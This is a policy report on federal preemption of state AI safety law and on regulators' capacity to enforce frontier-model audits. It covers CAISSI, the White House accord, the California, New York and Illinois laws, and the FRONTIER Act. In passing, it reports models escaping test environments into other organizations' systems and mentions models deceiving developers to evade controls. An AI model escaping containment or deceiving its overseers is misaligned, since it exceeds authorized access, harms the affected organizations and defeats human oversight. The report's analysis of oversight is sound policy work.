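# Can a Federal AI Safety Regulator Enforce Its Rules for Years? Capacity, Precedents and the Case for Preempting State Law

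## What a federal safety floor is and what enforcing it requires

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate the same conduct by a company. Where their rules conflict, federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". Under this principle, called preemption, a valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter to the extent Congress intends. How much state law Congress should preempt has become one of the main disputes in American AI policy. Several bills would require the largest AI developers to undergo safety audits under federal supervision, and some versions would bar states from imposing similar duties. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on the most capable models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study, covers.

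### One audit or two

A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling is a standard that they may not exceed. Suppose a federal law requires every large AI developer to undergo one safety audit a year, and a state wants to require two. The state can require the second audit only if Congress has written the law as a floor.

The difference between a federal floor and a ceiling can come down to a line of statutory text. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer by attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, collects the usual wordings. A ceiling often bans state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court reads those words strictly. In a 2012 case about California slaughterhouses, the Court ruled against California because its rules went beyond the federal ones, even though the companies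 could obey both at once. Under the same wording, a state audit requirement for AI developers that went beyond the federal one would presumably be struck down too, even if developers could easily comply with both.

A floor usually depends on a savings clause, a passage in a federal law that preserves named state powers or lawsuits. The one in the federal hazardous waste statute provides that nothing in the statute prevents a state from imposing requirements "more stringent" than the federal regulations. A similar clause in an AI law would let the state require its second audit.

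Other savings clauses protect lawsuits by letting state law hold a company liable even if it complies with the federal standard. Someone harmed by a developer's model might still sue, even if the developer had passed its yearly audit. But these clauses do not always preserve such suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on one to hold that federal car-safety law did not expressly preempt claims against a carmaker, but it then held that federal law preempted the same claims by implication.

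Implied preemption also matters when Congress writes nothing about the states. A court must then decide whether a company could obey both laws, whether the state law obstructs a federal purpose, and whether federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room. The Supreme Court has put nuclear safety in that last category. An AI law with no preemption clause would therefore not automatically be a floor. Whether the state could still require its second audit would depend on how a judge interpreted Congress's purpose.

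Congress can also choose an arrangement between a floor and a ceiling, in which states cannot write different rules but can enforce the federal ones. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how Congress did this with nutrition labels around 1990. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, so Congress set tough rules that states could enforce but not change. In the audit example, the state could no longer require a second audit, but it could sue a developer for skipping the first.

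### From rule to penalty

An audit requirement does nothing by itself. Hung (2026) writes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that a technical standard nobody enforces or adopts "is inert". In this report, enforcement capacity means the legal powers, money, skilled staff, access to information and political freedom to act that a regulator needs to enforce its rules. The one-audit rule needs all of these at different points.

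Someone first has to write the rule in enough detail to enforce it. A statute may require "an audit" and leave an agency to decide which models need one, which tests the auditor must run and what counts as failing. To do this, the agency needs the power to issue binding rules and staff who understand how developers train and test models. Those staff are expensive because the regulated companies compete to hire them. If the agency never finishes the rule, or writes one so loose that every developer passes, the statute still requires an annual audit but doesn't hold developers to a meaningful safety standard.

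An auditor then examines the developer, and what the auditor learns depends mostly on access. An auditor who sees only the public version of a model and a slide deck about internal testing can formally complete an audit but learn very little. A useful examination probably requires access to internal test results, incident records, models the company uses in-house but has not released, and employees who can speak freely. A private auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient.

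Suppose the auditor finds that the developer skipped a dangerous-capability test it had promised to run. Someone at the agency then has to read the auditor's report and judge whether the omission was serious, which is hard for a regulator with a dozen reports and two people qualified to assess them.

To order a correction, the agency needs legal authority over the developer and leaders willing to use it. Freedom from political pressure matters most at this stage, because a company ordered to delay a release can appeal to members of Congress or the White House and argue, sometimes sincerely, that the delay would help a foreign rival. A regulator can also be captured, or steered towards the interests of the industry it regulates, without bribery. Officials who rely on a company for technical information, or who hope to work there later, may come to see its problems much as the company does.

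Collecting a penalty takes lawyers, evidence that stands up in court, and often years. How well it deters violations also depends on its size relative to the company's revenue. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill from June 2026, set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A year-long violation would therefore cost at most $365 million. That would be ruinous for a company just above the draft's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but a developer with $50 billion in revenue would lose about 0.7 percent of it and might reasonably treat the penalty as a cost of doing business.

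These weaknesses compound. A penalty requires five things: the rule must cover the violation, the auditor must see it, and the agency must recognize the problem, order a correction and collect the penalty. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of happening, a violation ends in a penalty about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each chance is 60 percent, the figure falls to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, and enforcement does not need to punish every violation, since companies often comply because they expect to be caught. But a budget cut rarely damages only one step, because the same appropriation pays for the people who write rules, read reports and go to court.

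### Why a rule can outlast its enforcement

A federal statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, which takes both chambers and normally the president's signature. The funding and leadership needed to enforce it are much less durable. Congress typically funds agencies a year at a time. Presidents choose agency leaders, and elections can replace the president every four years and the House majority every two. An agency can therefore lose most of its ability to enforce a law even while its legal powers stay the same.

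The result may be a lapse, a period in which a regulator keeps its legal powers but largely stops using them. An unfilled director's post, a hiring freeze or an instruction to close old cases can cause a lapse without anyone voting for it. Courts offer limited help because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

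Preemption, by contrast, usually lasts as long as the statute. The federal car-safety law, which Adkins and colleagues quote, bars a state from setting a different standard whenever a federal standard on the same aspect of performance "is in effect". That wording applies whether or not anyone checks cars against the federal standard. In the audit example, the agency might read every audit and pursue every fault in the first year, but by the sixth have lost half its staff and file the audits unread. A federal ceiling would still prevent the state from requiring its second audit, while a floor would allow it, provided the state had its own auditors and money, which it might also lack.

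Congress can narrow the gap with a sunset, which Duke University (2022) defines as an automatic repeal of a section of a law or the entire law. The June 2026 draft would have ended its preemption of state law after three years, along with the powers of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which it put in charge of the audits. Roll Call reports that the draft also authorized $100 million for the center in each of fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029. But an authorization only permits spending. Congress supplies the money in separate appropriations and can supply less, or none. The draft would therefore have preempted state law for three years whether or not Congress fully funded the center.

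### The dispute since 2025

The first major attempt at preemption included no federal rule. A provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget measure, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", as well as laws on AI systems and automated decisions. In the audit example, developers would have faced neither a federal nor a state audit. Hung reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on July 1, 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the provision historically unusual, because when Congress has preempted state law on a new technology, it has typically put a federal rule in its place.

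President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The order could not write that standard into law, so it relied on pressure, with a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and instructions to agencies to restrict funding for states that strayed from the administration's approach. By March 2026, two attempts to pass preemption by attaching it to unrelated legislation had failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

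On March 20 the White House published a legislative framework, which the law firm Goodwin analyzed in *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). It called on Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States would have kept their general laws, their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own use of AI. The framework also urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead. Enforcement capacity would be hardest to find under this version of preemption, because it would limit state law without creating a dedicated federal agency.

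Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It came much closer to a trade. States would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but not their use or deployment. In return, the federal government would have required audits of the largest developers, and state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce some of the standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling".

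After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption, as described in an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, and introduced the part of the draft on the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A state most likely could not have required a second audit for that purpose.

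Over the autumn, the politics shifted toward a federal floor that would leave stronger state laws in place. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for a strong federal floor and warned against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". On November 19, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither House proposal would preempt stronger state laws, nor would the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff. They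 call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The shift has occurred only in proposals, none of which Congress has enacted. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, so the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Most of that act's requirements would not take effect for 18 months. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but President Trump, who has pressed for a single national standard, keeps his veto, so a ceiling could easily return as a condition of his signature.

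It remains an open question how far states should give up their own rules in return for a federal promise to enforce. They could give up all of them for ten years, as in the 2025 moratorium, or only those on model development for three years. They could stop writing rules but continue enforcing federal ones. Or they could give up nothing and treat any federal enforcement as an addition to their own work.

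## Who checks frontier AI developers today

As of December 2026, no federal agency can order a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, to undergo a safety audit. The Commerce Department has a small center that tests models when companies agree to submit them, and the White House has written promises from six companies. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. New York's similar law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a law that requires outside audits.

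### A testing center that cannot compel

The closest thing to a federal AI safety regulator is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The June draft bill would have put it in charge of audits. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then gave it its current name in autumn 2026, when "super intelligence" became the administration's official term for AI.

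CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no regulatory role. The center therefore cannot demand a company's internal test results, fine the company or delay a release. It examines models before release under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. The newsletter Superintelligence reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026. The advantage of voluntary testing is that a company may show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But the company also decides how much to show, and it can presumably show less after a bad result.

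The executive branch created the center and no statute establishes it, so a later administration could probably fold it into another office without asking Congress. Congress does fund it, with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British body.

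The AP story calls the center "tiny". As a rough estimate, if a technical employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million would employ about 33 people and leave nothing for computing time. The true headcount could be higher if other agencies lend staff, or lower if testing uses much of the budget. Either way, a few dozen people would have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that escape their developers' control, at several companies that each release new models several times a year.

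The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated Fall's appointment had always been interim, and that officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In early November they still had not. Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was also serving as acting director, which probably left him little time to recruit specialists or argue for a bigger budget.

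Over the same period, the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Publicity is the main pressure the center can apply, because a company has some reason to fix a problem that its customers and rivals can read about. The end of publication might matter little if the center could fine companies. An unpublished report might still persuade the developer, or an official with more power, to act, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

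### The informal line to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising the center's officials. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so the evidence for this arrangement is fairly thin and its terms are unknown.

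Some critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings about cyberattacks or bioweapons to please the technology industry. The halt in publishing makes this worry harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot compare what the center's testers found with what officials later said about a model. An acting director who hopes for more money next year may also soften a finding without any order from the White House.

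Others think, also plausibly, that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. CAISSI cannot make a developer do anything, while the White House persuaded the heads of some of the world's largest companies to sign a safety agreement in September. A worrying test result may have more effect if it reaches the president's staff than if it stays in a NIST database. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, had already asked policymakers to give it more money and support, so not every developer wants a weaker tester.

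A larger budget request or a return to publishing would support the optimistic reading, but neither had appeared by early November. Even if that reading is right, the center's influence depends on an informal arrangement that the next president or chief of staff could quickly end.

### Attempts to give the center a budget and a statute

Congress could make the center more durable by writing it into law. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill from Rep. Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. That would be double the center's current budget but only about a quarter of its British counterpart's.

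Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but feared that a fight over the figure would endanger the bill. Obernolte conceded, according to Roll Call, that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. That is fair, because Congress has not settled the center's duties. A center that runs a few voluntary tests might manage on $20 million, but one that licenses auditors, reads their reports and takes developers to court could hardly do so.

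The cap on experts may matter as much as the budget, since an agency can contract out computing more easily than the work of judging test results. Both amendments would have addressed problems that Congress can fix with one sentence of legislation, but the bill's supporters postponed both in June. The center's budget was still $10 million in November. The FRONTIER Act would put a new office in the Commerce Department in charge of enforcement.

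### What the government has done without a regulator

The center has gone without a permanent director, but on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a review of advanced models before their release. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Companies that take part may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

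The NSA has far more money, computing power and staff with security clearances than CAISSI. But its review is voluntary and secret, and it concentrates on whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the review framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass or whether passing means much.

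Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The department used export control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bullock, a researcher on AI law, does not say whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes, possibly unlawfully, and gave the company no due process.

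Fable returned after some weeks with new guardrails. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported request from the White House. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public never learned what had made these models too dangerous to release. The federal government can therefore stop a frontier developer quickly. But a company cannot prepare for a standard it has never seen, and an export order does not require anyone to re-examine the developer's safety practices the following year. The power is better suited to an emergency than to routine supervision, and its use depends on who is in office.

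### The White House accord

The broadest federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists several alarming disclosures that preceded the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

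The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
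3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design resembles how large companies organize financial reporting, and it is sensible. The internal team may catch problems that the engineers overlook, and the auditor may alert the board to problems that management would rather ignore.

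The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration set some on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The December statement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent, in place of xAI.

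*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, 2026, then spend most of 2027 negotiating what the auditor may look at.

The contract itself can also be weak. Desai, who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, notes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. Another auditor might accept a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter standards for auditors, but the objection doesn't depend on trusting an audit firm, because two companies could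 both keep the promise to hire an auditor while buying examinations of very different depth.

It is unclear who is responsible for checking the companies' compliance. The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In November the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The task force can at least ask about the December dates, but so far the only reviewers with scheduled meetings are the companies' own board committees.

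*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also allow the industry to form a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The securities industry has one, FINRA, which writes rules for brokers and fines those who break them. FINRA can do this because federal law requires most brokers to join such a body and lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, oversee it. Without a similar law, AI companies could leave their organization rather than pay its fines.

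The accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might conceivably face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission, which has pursued companies for breaking their published privacy promises. The accord's loose wording would make that claim hard to win.

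Still, the accord may do some good. A bill passed this winter would take many months to produce its first audit, while the signatories have promised to have auditors under contract by the end of December. Executives who signed a public pledge beside the president may be embarrassed to break it, and the text leaves open the option of turning the measures into law later. Thorough first audits would give Congress a working model to copy. But people outside the companies may struggle to find out if the audits are shallow, since the published deadlines do not include one for releasing the results.

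### Three state laws on one template

Only state law currently has binding rules written for frontier developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a basic design, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them in detail. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in what happens after a developer publishes and reports.

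| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Power to write detailed rules | No power to set minimum quality for frameworks | Some, held by the Department of Financial Services | None stated explicitly |
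| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In California and New York, the attorney general enforces the law by suing for civil penalties, and Illinois uses much the same approach. These offices employ many capable litigators, but they also handle other work, such as consumer fraud, antitrust and environmental cases. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes. None of the three states has published how many people or how much money it devotes to these laws, so their capacity is harder to measure than that of CAISSI, which has $10 million.

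There is no public sign of an enforcement action under any of the three laws. It is too early to conclude anything from this about New York. Illinois's law was not in effect when Bullock wrote about it in July, and a law that Illinois passes in the spring normally takes effect the following January 1 unless its text sets another date. California has had eleven months to enforce its law. The public record there is consistent with every developer having complied, but also with nobody in the state government having been able to look closely enough to find a violation.

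SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer that fails to publish its documents, makes false statements in them, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The state can easily tell when a document is missing. To prove that a company broke its framework, however, it would need to know what happened during internal testing, and SB 53 gives it no auditor to find out. The law relies heavily on employees instead. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers and require developers to tell covered staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Relying on employees costs less than hiring inspectors and sometimes works well, but only if someone inside notices the problem and is willing to report it.

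Incident reports also have gaps. State definitions of an incident often require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A model that got out of a test environment and into another company's network, as in the cases Anthropic disclosed, might therefore fall outside these definitions if it caused no such harm and did not deceive its developer.

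A $1 million penalty would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.002 percent of that revenue. The June federal draft limited a continuing violation to one penalty a day. The state laws do not clearly set such a limit, so a determined attorney general might multiply the amount by counting several violations at once. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

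### Could a state run a technical audit?

Bullock argues that states could not supervise frontier developers well even if they tried. In his view, a state such as Illinois has at best a small fraction of the federal government's regulatory expertise and money. Federal agencies have spent decades turning short statutes into detailed technical rules. He also doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise California software companies with the same rigor, partly because the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere.

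Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but there is little settled practice for auditing a frontier model, and nobody licenses the auditors. Since developers hire and pay them, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, restrained mainly by the threat of later lawsuits. The law doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write conflict-of-interest rules or ban a bad auditor.

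His other example is xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, has often warned that superintelligence could threaten human existence. Yet the framework that xAI published under SB 53 describes its risk practices only briefly and in general terms. Bullock judges that it complies with the law anyway, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. Under SB 53, a more careful developer also takes on more legal risk than one with a thin framework, because it makes more commitments that it could break.

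No court has ruled on xAI's document, so "complies" is Bullock's reading. More importantly, the example is weaker evidence about state capacity than it appears. California could hire a hundred machine learning experts and still be unable to reject the framework, because the legislature chose a law that sets no minimum quality. The state lacks legal power, which the legislature could grant in one session. Illinois's problem is also partly a lack of legal power. Bullock's argument is stronger for staff and technical knowledge, which take longer to acquire.

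His comparison is also between what the federal government could do and what the states do now. In December 2026, the federal government has an AI center with $10 million, an acting director and no power to compel. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI at all by gutting agencies. Bullock himself doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritize AI audits under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. He wants Congress to start building expertise anyway, because it takes years and a future administration may need it in a hurry. But he opposed the June draft as written because it would have preempted so much state law.

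New York may soon provide better evidence. Its Department of Financial Services examines banks and insurers and has had detailed cybersecurity rules for them since 2017, so it has experience with technical supervision. From January it can start to test the limits of its rulemaking power under the RAISE Act. If it can make xAI publish a fuller framework than California could, the states mainly lacked legal power. Bullock's case will look considerably stronger if the department cannot find the staff to judge the framework, or if a court rules that it has exceeded its authority.

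## The FRONTIER Act: how its enforcement would work

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the federal government require the largest AI developers to submit to outside audits, a power it now lacks. LegiScan's page tracking the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists four cosponsors besides Obernolte and Trahan, two from each party, and shows that the bill was referred in July to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing models.

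Trahan has published only a summary of her November revisions, so the July bill is more useful to test. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is 74 pages long and detailed enough for readers to work out who must act at each step and what happens if nobody does.

### Which developers it covers

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

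| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Registration, a published framework, a yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

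Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly belong in the top tier, along with perhaps three or four others. The June draft's revenue threshold would not have covered a well-funded lab with no products on the market.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If they stay the same, cheaper computing will gradually bring more companies under the law. But if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

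### Registration, frameworks and the yearly audit

Starting a year after enactment, a large developer would have to register with the Under Secretary to build or run a frontier model. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. This is probably the easiest duty to enforce, since a government lawyer can check whether a company has registered without help from technical staff.

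By the same date, the developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The bill lists nine topics the framework must cover, including how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks. If the Under Secretary never does, developers would still need a framework, but it would only have to address the listed topics. California's rules work roughly this way now.

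The bill also has a drafting gap, because the section that imposes the duty and the penalty for breaking it does not mention the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* treats those requirements as binding, and a judge probably would too, but a company with a thin framework could argue that they are not.

Each year a large developer must also hire a third party to audit whether it has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the auditor needs no license, and a company that commits to little in its framework can pass easily.

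The developer publishes a redacted version of the audit within 30 days and sends it to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general. It is unclear whether the Under Secretary also sees the full version, because one clause grants access to a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. If the auditor finds that the company skipped a promised test, the audit report must describe the omission. But until the next audit, the company owes nothing unless someone in government reads the report and decides to sue.

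### Licensed auditors for the largest companies

Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor that the Under Secretary licenses. An IVO judges whether the developer's controls are good enough, which matters more than whether the developer kept its promises. It can demand unredacted records and interview staff, and it must report at least every six months. Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has less chance to soften a finding before officials see it.

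An IVO can find controls acceptable even for a model with a substantial catastrophic risk, if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, taking account of probability and magnitude. For example, a hypothetical model with a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of 100 lives. At $13 million a life, roughly the value US regulators have typically used, that loss is $1.3 billion, so the model would pass if its anticipated benefits were $2 billion. An IVO might reasonably weigh the deaths more heavily, but the bill does not require it to, and the developer will usually supply the estimate of benefits.

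An applicant for a license must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate assessment plan. The Under Secretary must revoke the license of an IVO that departs materially from its plan or approves models that turn out to have inadequate controls. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It lets each developer choose its own IVO, which the developer would presumably also pay.

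Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs careful. The bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Insurers would probably welcome this immunity, and few firms might enter the market without it. But it leaves losing its license as the main penalty an IVO faces, so a careless IVO would have little to fear if the licensing office stopped working.

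The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the office then took six months to approve an applicant, it would issue the first license in mid-2028. Developers would have until mid-2029 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2029, almost a year into the next president's term. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin, and developers could operate without one legally.

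### Incident reports and emergency orders

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The bill's definition of an incident, unlike many state definitions, includes some events that harm nobody, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or "loss of control" of a model. The bill does not define loss of control. A model that broke out of a test environment would seem to qualify, but a developer might disagree, especially if the developer regained control within minutes.

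The Under Secretary must review each developer's report but need not act on it. The bill provides no power to subpoena records or inspect premises, so the Under Secretary's office would depend heavily on what the developer chose to include. Employees could also use the confidential channel, which accepts reports from the public, but they would have no federal protection from being fired for it. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to *US Federal*, a law-firm summary by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, but the July bill dropped them.

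An IVO that finds inadequate controls and an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An IVO that fails to do so can lose its license, but the bill sets no fine. Smaller frontier developers have no IVO, so nobody outside those companies would have a duty to alert the Secretary to a dangerous model.

The Secretary may then suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close to allow it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Keeping a model offline for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

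These deadlines protect the company from an official who suspends a model and then takes no further action. They also mean the government can lose its order by acting too slowly. A company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the request to decide. If the company waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes all 30, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. If the decision comes a week late, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

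The bill doesn't require the Secretary to issue an order, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* a court would be unlikely to force one. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, at least when officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason. But if the Secretary refuses to act, no other agency can restrict a model on that ground.

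### When the danger is serious but not imminent

Most bad audit findings would probably not be emergencies. Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, but that nobody could exploit the weakness for several months. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the government a summary with the IVO's opinion attached.

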